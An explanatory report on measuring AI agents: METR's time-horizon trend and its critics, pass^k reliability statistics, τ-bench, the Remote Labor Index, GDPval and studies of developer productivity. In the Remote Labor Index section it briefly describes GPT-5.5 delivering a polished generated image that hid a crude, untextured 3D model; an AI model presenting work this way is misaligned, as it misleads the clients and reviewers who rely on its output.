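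METR found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days), between the two TH1.1 figures of 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. This implies about tenfold growth in a year. The agreement across different sets of tasks is fairly good evidence that the fast pace of 2025 and 2026 was not just a quirk at the upper end of the old suite.

*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's coverage, says the original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, but the original 2025 paper found seven. The update, at 3.6 months, therefore confirms the faster pace that METR measured for recent models. Comparing 3.6 months with four understates how much the estimate has changed since the 2025 paper.

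People outside METR have also estimated time horizons. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organization 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. He inferred this from scores on other tests, using the past relationship between those scores and time horizons, so the estimate is reliable only if that relationship still holds.

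### Tasks that need judgement

METR measures the time horizon on tasks whose results a program can check, like the problems used to train reasoning models. Fast progress on these tasks may not carry over to work where success is hard to define or takes a long time to confirm, such as choosing a new direction for research.

METR's November report included two tasks of this sort. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

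According to the same account, METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The models seem to have improved considerably in that year without producing a design METR would use, probably because the bar marks competent work and METR wants something better before it builds a test. The raters are good judges because they would have to use the designs, but they are a small group with their own views on what a good evaluation looks like.

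Neither task gives METR a scale for drawing a trend line. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short, but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

Developers' own records also show that models do worse on the tasks employees give them than on METR's original suite, although they are improving on both. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October.

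### Realistic work and the people METR timed

Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argued that the benchmark gives almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He based part of his case on differences between the tasks and real work that METR listed in its own paper. A program scores every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and few tasks require careful use of a limited resource or carry a severe penalty for a mistake. These features make the tasks easier for every model than a typical job that takes a person the same time.

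Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the tidier half. The researchers also applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and again found exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time. They acknowledged that progress could still be slower on the full range of a software engineer's work.

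Witkin also objected that METR had timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR's own data support his objection to the choice of people. On a set of METR's internal programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might therefore take someone who knows the project between one and three hours. The shorter time is the relevant one for an employer who wants to know whether a model can replace experienced staff.

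An error of this kind changes the height of the line but may not change its slope. If every published horizon is ten times too long, the true values are 3.3 doublings behind. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach any given horizon about a year later than the chart shows. This is METR's strongest defence, but it works only if the horizons are overstated by the same factor over time.

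Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that METR's time horizons overstate the length of real tasks that models can finish. He calculated that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for faulty requests and tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are more than 30 times longer than either figure, a wider gap than the difference between newcomers and experts would suggest. He also found that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but if the gap keeps widening, a ten-fold correction won't be enough.

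### The 50% standard

After the Mythos Preview result, some commentators said the model had "broken" the graph. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, replied that a 50% success rate is a low bar, that the suite would still leave plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and that nobody had data at 95% or 99%. He is right that the suite was not exhausted at 80%. Naam reads the model's 80% horizon off METR's chart as four hours, well within the range of task lengths in the suite.

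METR reports both standards and finds similar growth at each. The 50% point is easier to estimate, because a faulty task or an unlucky attempt shifts it less than it shifts the point where a model almost never fails. A 50% success rate is also a higher bar than it sounds, since people succeeded in only about half of their attempts at the longer tasks, though some may have given up. Marcus's objection matters most for someone who wants to use a model unsupervised, because if the model fails half the time, a person has to check its work to find the failures.

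### No natural unit of ability

The deepest disagreement is over whether human time is a sensible scale for an AI's ability. In their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised the care that went into the tasks but called the premise flawed. One of the tasks, matching payments across currencies and time zones, took experts 23 hours 37 minutes on average. Marcus and Davis found it strange to measure a model's quality by such figures.

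Any task can be measured by how long it takes a person. GPT-2 could barely do the one-second tasks and later models could do all of them, so no single benchmark could have compared them. This common scale let METR put six years of models on one chart.

No single time horizon describes everything a model can do, because the horizon varies with the kind of work. In a follow-up, METR found roughly the same horizons for mathematics as for software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a computer screen, partly because the models are poor at interpreting images. OpenAI found no link between a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, and the price of each job, which ought to rise with the hours needed.

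A doubling of the horizon also reflects a fairly small gain in accuracy. On the curve for Opus 4.5, success on tasks at the old horizon rises from 50% to about 60% with each doubling. The logistic fit turns these gradual gains into repeated doublings, and *How to game the METR plot* reports that models' accuracy on the HCAST tasks alone predicts the same straight line on METR's chart. The doublings are real, but they depend on measuring difficulty in hours, and a different scale might show steady progress instead of exponential growth.

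METR has since tried a measure called the "expenditure horizon," which doesn't depend on passing or failing. It is the budget at which an AI agent and a person would get the same improvement for their money, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The agent is better value below that budget, and the person is better value above it.

METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours of work on each 1% improvement, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. Six models then started from the March 2026 record, each with a budget of up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvement that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, equivalent to 16 and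 24 hours of human work. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,300.

The result doesn't rely on an arbitrary pass mark, but it covers one project, where most of the easy improvements had already been made. It also depends on the cost of an improvement made by a human, which METR had to work out from interviews with two contributors and rough estimates from a language model.

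## How reliably agents repeat the same task

METR would give the same 50% time horizon to a model that always solves the same half of the tasks and a model that solves each task on half its attempts. An employer could learn which tasks the consistent model handles and give it only those, but would have to check everything the erratic model did.

People who test agents distinguish between capability (whether an agent can ever complete a task) and reliability. A reliable agent completes the task every time, still works after small changes in wording or tools, and fails in ways its users can predict.

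Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work with a dependable check, such as the Erdős problems, where one correct Lean proof is enough no matter how many attempts fail. Pass^k suits work that an agent does for thousands of customers with nobody checking.

### Customer service in τ-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k along with a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database of orders or bookings. Another language model, GPT-4, plays the customer from a script the agent can't see.

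In one script, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent succeeds only if it returns the bottle, changes nothing else in the database and tells her both amounts. A program checks this by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and searching the agent's replies for the amounts. The program misses some mistakes, and would pass an agent that broke the shop's policy by returning the bottle without asking Davis to confirm.

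GPT-4o, the best model Yao and colleagues tested, solved 61.2% of the 115 shop tasks on a single attempt and 35.2% of the 50 airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks, the chance of solving the same task in all eight attempts, was just under 25%. The agent's randomness was set to the minimum, so much of the variation came from the simulated customer, who worded the same request differently each time, as real customers would.

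To estimate pass^k for a task, they run it n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contain only successes:

pass^k = (ways to choose k from c) ÷ (ways to choose k from n)

An agent that succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts at a task has a pass^2 of 28 ÷ 45, or 62%, and a pass^8 of 1 ÷ 45, or 2%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

### Why attempts are not independent

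If an agent had a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would pass the same task eight times in a row 1.7% of the time (0.6⁸). GPT-4o's pass^8 was more than ten times higher because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that has just solved a task was probably given an easy one and is likely to solve it again. The table shows three imaginary agents, each with an average success rate of 60% over 100 tasks.

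| What the agent does | pass^8 |
|---|---|
| Solves every task 60% of the time | 1.7% |
| Solves 24 tasks always, 72 half the time and 4 never | 24.3% |
| Solves 60 tasks always and 40 never | 60% |

GPT-4o's results resemble the middle row. It handled some requests dependably, but most of its tasks could go either way.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a more recent audit of benchmark scores, found the same mixture in five attempts by a Claude Sonnet model at each of 87 tasks. The model passed 19.3% of attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the model would have passed all five on about 0.03% of tasks, but it did so on 12 tasks, or 13.8%. It passed another 12 tasks only some of the time, and running each task once would not have distinguished the two groups. Differences between tasks explained 78% of the variation in scores, and chance variation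 between attempts at the same task explained the rest.

### How errors add up over a long task

In a long task, an agent must also succeed repeatedly within a single attempt. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the task, the chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would then finish a 50-step task 60.5% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would finish it 95.1% of the time.

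Repairing errors helps almost as much as avoiding them. If an agent makes mistakes on 1% of steps and fixes 80% of those mistakes, 0.2% of steps have uncorrected errors, and the agent completes a 50-step task 90.5% of the time (0.998⁵⁰).

| Steps | 99% per step | 99% per step, with 80% of errors repaired | 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 90.5% | 95.1% |
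| 200 | 13.4% | 67.0% | 81.9% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 36.8% | 60.6% |

An 80% repair rate is higher than self-correction experiments on reasoning models have found. Google DeepMind's specially trained model fixed only 14.5% of its wrong first answers, and at that rate the 50-step figure would be 65%. Agents can often correct mistakes more easily, though, because a failed command usually returns an error message, unlike a wrong answer to a mathematics problem.

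Real steps rarely fit the formula. If a task consists of 49 trivial steps and one hard decision, the average success rate per step is a poor guide to the result. Many wrong steps do no harm, as when a search finds nothing and the agent tries different words. Other errors cause more errors, because the agent reads its earlier output before each new step. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, and that their performance can collapse within 16 steps when they direct their own work. The formula would overestimate how often such agents succeed. "Step" also has no fixed size, since a single command can rename a file or rewrite a program.

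### Ord's half-life model

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, found a way to avoid counting steps. Like METR, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measures a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. He assumes that the agent's risk of failing, or hazard rate, is the same for each of those minutes. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

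success rate = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life succeeds on 71% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Under this model, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work in a row.

The half-life also determines every other horizon. The 80% horizon should be 32% of the 50% horizon (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5), the 90% horizon about a seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Ord drew these curves over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fit about as well as METR's logistic curves, with one fewer number to adjust. He did not compare the two statistically.

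METR's measurements don't support the 32% figure. In the paper Ord used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord considered that close enough to 32%, given the noise. But the revised version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports that models' 80% horizons are between a quarter and a sixth of their 50% horizons, so 32% is consistently too high.

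Claude Opus 4.5 is much further from the half-life model's predictions. Its 80% horizon is 27 minutes, or 9% of its 50% horizon, compared with a predicted 93 minutes. The half-life model also predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed on 94% of 27-minute tasks. On METR's curve it succeeds on 80%, so it fails about three times as often as predicted.

### Why short tasks fail so often

One explanation, which Ord suggested in a footnote, is that some tasks may be harder than others of the same length, so that each has its own half-life. Suppose 40% of tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and 60% have a half-life of 20 hours. The 50% horizon is then about 5 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon about 28 minutes, again 9% as long. The hard tasks produce many failures at short lengths, and the easy ones keep the success rate up at long lengths. One agent's curve could not show whether tasks differ in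 this way or the hazard rate falls during each task.

Ord has since come to favour a falling rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, posted in February 2026, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that used a more flexible curve:

success rate = 2^(−(t ÷ h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the risk of failing falls as the task goes on. The new analysis put k at about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, close to what METR found for most models. To match METR's horizons for Opus 4.5, k would have to be about 0.48, but the analysis estimated a value similar to those of the other models, which puzzled Ord. He thought noise might be responsible, though the faulty tasks that METR later removed or rewrote could also have lowered the model's 80% horizon.

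Estimates for very high reliability depend almost entirely on which curve is used. Ord notes that the new curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's logistic curve implies, and that the data can't show which is right.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show that the risk of failure falls within a task, because a mix of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Repeated attempts provide a better test. If the failure rate is constant within each task, passing a one-hour task four times in a row is as hard as passing a four-hour task once, provided the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The 50% horizon for four successes in a row should therefore be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites measurements that put it at more than two-fifths.

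This suggests that the risk of failure rises during a task, which is the opposite of Ord's revised view. Zhao's own estimates also suggest a rising risk for the five strongest models in METR's original data. For the newer data, the result depends on which tasks Zhao includes. With only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, none of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise. The test also assumes that only difficulty links attempts at the same task, which METR's data can't confirm. Even a clear rise could instead mean that tasks get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Telling these explanations apart would take experiments that give agents the same task at several lengths.

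### Reliability and accuracy since 2024

Passing every time is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divides them into 12 measures.

| Dimension | Question | How the group tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Compares results, actions and costs over five attempts |
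| Robustness | Does it cope with small changes? | Rewords the request, changes data formats or makes tools fail |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Asks it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Has a language model review the record of its actions |

The Princeton University group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The group dropped the other 24 because earlier researchers had found errors in them. An agent may fail a task every time because the task's answer key is wrong, which makes the agent look consistently bad.

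Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score, an average of the first three dimensions, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents generally handled tool failures well, but some did much worse when a request was simply reworded. Newer models' average confidence matched their average success rate more closely. On GAIA, however, they were no better at telling which tasks they would fail, and some were worse. The newest models broke rules much less often. The overall score excludes safety because a good average could hide a rare disaster.

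The way the group scores consistency accounts for part of the slow progress. For a task on which the agent succeeds a fraction p of the time, the score is

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds on all five attempts scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An agent that goes from never solving a task to solving it four times out of five has become more useful, but its consistency score falls from 1 to 0.36. This scoring may help explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones. Robustness scores for tool failures had little room to rise because they were already near their maximum. The study gives good evidence that greater accuracy did not bring greater consistency, but weaker evidence about how much faster one improved than the other, because the two are measured on different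 scales.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with perfect accuracy would be reliable, but argue that current models are too far from perfect for capability alone to make them reliable. Two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in reliability, because one may fail on a known group of tasks and the other on different tasks each time.

### Repeated attempts by the models of 2026

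OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, scores far higher on pass^k, which rewards both accuracy and consistency, than GPT-5.2, released nine months earlier. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks that each model attempted 20 times. The success rate on single attempts rose from 46.3% for GPT-5.2 to 58.3% for GPT-6 Astra, while pass^20 roughly quadrupled, from 11.8% to 46.9%. Claude Opus 5 had a slightly higher pass^20, at 47.5%.

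Other models solved nearly everything at least once but few tasks every time.

| Model | At least one success in 20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.9% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 11.8% |

The pass^20 figures slightly overstate reliability. The benchmark raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power, so a task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 0.36 of a pass instead of zero. GPT-5.2 passed all 20 attempts on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%.

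*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that a strong computer-use agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. The paper attributes the inconsistency to randomness while the agent runs, variation in how it approaches the task, and ambiguous instructions. If a request has two reasonable readings, an agent may choose different ones on different attempts, and a clearer request would fix that without any change to the model.

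*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gave models five attempts at each of a set of programming tasks in unfamiliar code. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But Astra earned full marks all five times on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Opus 5.5. So Opus 5.5 would be the better choice for a team that can test several attempts and keep the best, and Astra would be better for one that needs its only attempt to be right. Claude Fable 5.1's results on individual tasks varied the most, but its good and bad attempts cancelled out, so its overall score was the most stable from run to run.

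Other failures hardly vary. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analysis, found that 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero on one category of task, and the best scored 11%. Retrying helps little on such tasks, but a user who knows about the weakness can give them to a person.

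## Agents doing paid work

Altman predicted that agents might start doing paid work in 2025 and change what companies produce. METR's tasks and τ-bench's customer requests don't directly test either claim, because researchers designed them to evaluate agents.

In autumn 2025, two groups published benchmarks built from the work of professionals, with very different results. The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index to a standard a client would accept. On OpenAI's GDPval, experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's 47.6% of the time.

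### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) mostly from jobs that freelancers had already done. They hired 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, collected 550 projects and kept 240 (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). Each project has a client's brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished work. The projects include 3D models, architectural drawings, videos, music and data analysis. The projects took a median of 11.5 hours and an average of 28.9, and cost $633 on average.

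In one project, the agent has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, and the only input file is a voiceover recording. In another, it has to remodel a client's engagement ring around a stone of a different shape and produce realistic images of the ring in two kinds of gold.

People judge the results, because no program can tell whether a client would like an animation. An evaluator compares the agent's files with the professional's and chooses one of three grades:

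1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. The work meets the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. The work meets that standard and is better overall than the professional's.

The automation rate is the percentage of projects with a grade of 2 or 3. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Mazeika and colleagues report that they agreed more than 94% of the time. Agreement would be high even by chance, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²).

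When Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* launched in October 2025, the commercial agent Manus had the best score, 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. GPT-5 scored 1.7%. According to the RLI results page, 45.6% of the failed projects had poor-quality work and 35.7% were incomplete, with missing files or videos that stopped early. Agents did best at sound effects, logos, written reports and looking up data.

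### From 2.5% to 15.8%

Scores have since risen about sixfold.

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The last three scores date from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reported that the Center's first score for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

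The agents' working conditions also changed. At launch, they had an hour and up to $30 of computing per project, and little of the software they needed was installed. By July, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics processor when a project needed one, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A separate critic agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Some of the rise from 2.5% therefore comes from better equipment. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 can be compared more directly because both worked under the July conditions, although Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50. The Center set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token.

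If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, each accepted project would have cost about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158, the share accepted), more than the $633 an average project cost the client. The actual cost was lower because most projects finished within budget, but it doesn't include the time people would spend identifying the acceptable work.

Flaws in the agents' work are difficult to find. GPT-5.5 was asked to produce a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic images of it. Its image looked good but came from an image generator, and only someone who opened the 3D file would notice that the model in it was crude and untextured. The Center also tried using an AI judge and adjusted it until its verdicts matched people's on earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, where people accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where people accepted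 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

The Center found that agents' success rate stayed level or rose slightly on projects that took professionals longer, so METR's method of fitting a time horizon does not work here. Agents still fail at some jobs that a skilled person finishes quickly, such as transcribing music, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

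### GDPval and the blind comparison

For *GDPval*, OpenAI started from occupations instead of finished jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy, including lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and editors, and recruited people with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Experts graded the models' work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published.

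In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quotation spreadsheet from a customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, with results in text or ordinary office files.

For each task, an expert in the same occupation reads the request and ranks unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and the others by models. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons in which its work wins or ties. OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three graders assess each attempt. A single comparison took over an hour. The blinding wasn't perfect, because Grok sometimes named itself in its answers.

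Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first GDPval results, 47.6%. GPT-5 followed instructions and calculated more accurately, but lost points on formatting. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties). OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra don't include GDPval.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, runs its own version of the test and found that Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, by about 45 Elo points. Elo ratings are calculated from the results of head-to-head contests, and a 45-point gap means the stronger model wins about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task at its highest effort, while Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped working too soon.

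### Why the two tests disagree

Most of the gap seems to come from the kind of work tested. The RLI excluded jobs that evaluators can't inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming, which gave more weight to video, 3D design and other visual work, where models are weakest. GDPval's letters, spreadsheets and reports are much closer to what developers train models to produce. Despite their names, neither test is a representative sample of paid work, and the one that more closely resembles the job in question is more useful to an employer than the average of the two.

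Longer RLI projects are no harder for the agents than shorter ones. Consistency matters more than length, because an RLI project often has several parts that must agree with each other. A house design fails if the floor plan and the rendered images show different layouts, even if each is good by itself.

The judging rules also widen the gap between the scores. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so GDPval's rule is not obviously easier, but its experts only have to choose the better of two documents, not decide whether either is good enough to use. GDPval's graders also disagreed with each other 29% of the time. If one document in each pair really is better and each grader spots it with the same probability, graders must be right about 82% of the time to agree 71% of the time. A model whose work was always worse would then still score about 18%, and one whose work was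 always better would score only about 82%. This estimate ignores ties, but it shows why a GDPval score near zero is almost impossible and why 74% may already be close to the ceiling.

Another explanation, from the Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, is that GDPval supplies detailed instructions while real freelance briefs leave much unsaid. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models do worse on GDPval when given less context. But the RLI's freelancers supplied everything needed to finish each job, and reviewers asked them for anything missing. Brand and Burnham classify both tests as giving the agent only the necessary information. Neither test requires an agent to ask a colleague what the client meant or work out which of several files is current.

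APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, does require some searching. Its 480 tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law come with folders full of irrelevant and half-finished documents. Each task takes a person about two hours, much less than a GDPval task, yet the best score in February was 30%. The clutter isn't the only reason for the low score, because reviewers also rewrote tasks to make them harder for models, and AI judges mark the answers against a list of required facts.

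Snorkel AI's newer *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* tests models of late 2026 on 122 professional workflows with verifiable results. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of them and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%, a difference of four tasks. Both models would probably score much lower on the RLI, because models have improved fastest at work with verifiable results.

A success rate well below half can still save time. Suppose a professional lets the agent try, checks the result and redoes the job from scratch if it isn't good enough:

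hours spent = checking time + (1 − success rate) × hours without AI

For a seven-hour GDPval task at a score of 47.6%, having an agent try first saves time if checking its work takes less than about 3.3 hours. For an average RLI project of 28.9 hours, that limit rose from 43 minutes at the launch score of 2.5% to about 4.6 hours at Fable 5's 15.8%. These figures assume that the checker never accepts bad work and that failed attempts are worthless. GDPval's preference scores are also only a rough proxy for usable work. A professional who knows which jobs an agent does reliably can save more time than these averages imply.

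### METR's trials with programmers

Neither benchmark measures what happens when people use agents in their own jobs. METR tried to measure this with programmers, who adopted these tools earliest. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers thought AI had made them faster.

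METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February (METR, 2026).

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Original developers who returned | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup. Some people were already citing the 18% as a measured productivity gain, which Bowley (2026), a software developer and blogger, warned against in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

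The design broke down because developers had come to depend on the tools. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take four hours without AI. AI halves the time on five and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds from the trial four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining six is about 8%.

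Developers who ran several agents at once worked on something else while they waited, so the hours they recorded for a task no longer showed how much of their day it took. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured, and the selection effects mostly support that. It is reasonable to conclude that AI sped up these developers by early 2026, but the trial can't show by how much. Randomly assigning developers, rather than tasks, to work with or without AI would stop them from choosing which tasks to include, but even more of them might then refuse to take part.

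### More code, few more releases

Faster programming doesn't necessarily lead to more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They combined the developers' public activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They then compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who may have been using AI privately.

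Developers save their changes in batches called commits, ask colleagues to approve them in a pull request, and eventually package a version for users, called a release. The table gives the combined effect of automatic code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Stage | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
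| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and at zero, more of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other.

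A simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weights, shows what 0.25 implies. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort that turns it into finished software, both set to 1 before AI:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and adding more code can't raise it further. The full model links several stages, so these figures are close to the measured 30% partly by luck. But the pattern means that a better coding agent would add little to the number of releases unless it also took over reviewing and the other work that follows.

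Demirer and colleagues did not run a randomized trial, and developers may adopt an agent just as they start a busy new project. The researchers found no difference in trend between adopters and the comparison group before adoption, and they checked their method by applying it to coding tools without AI. Their data exclude software that companies build for internal use, where agents might be helping a lot without any effect on public releases.

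The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and Google's browser extension store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data don't distinguish between these explanations.

### What firms report in 2026

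Most public statistics on AI measure how widely people use it and give little information about what they gain from it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that corporate investment in AI more than doubled in 2025, and that about 53% of people had adopted generative AI within three years of its mass-market launch. Neither figure separates agents from chatbots. More specifically, METR put the share of GitHub commits written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at about 4% in February. As the study of releases shows, a commit doesn't necessarily lead to a product that somebody uses.

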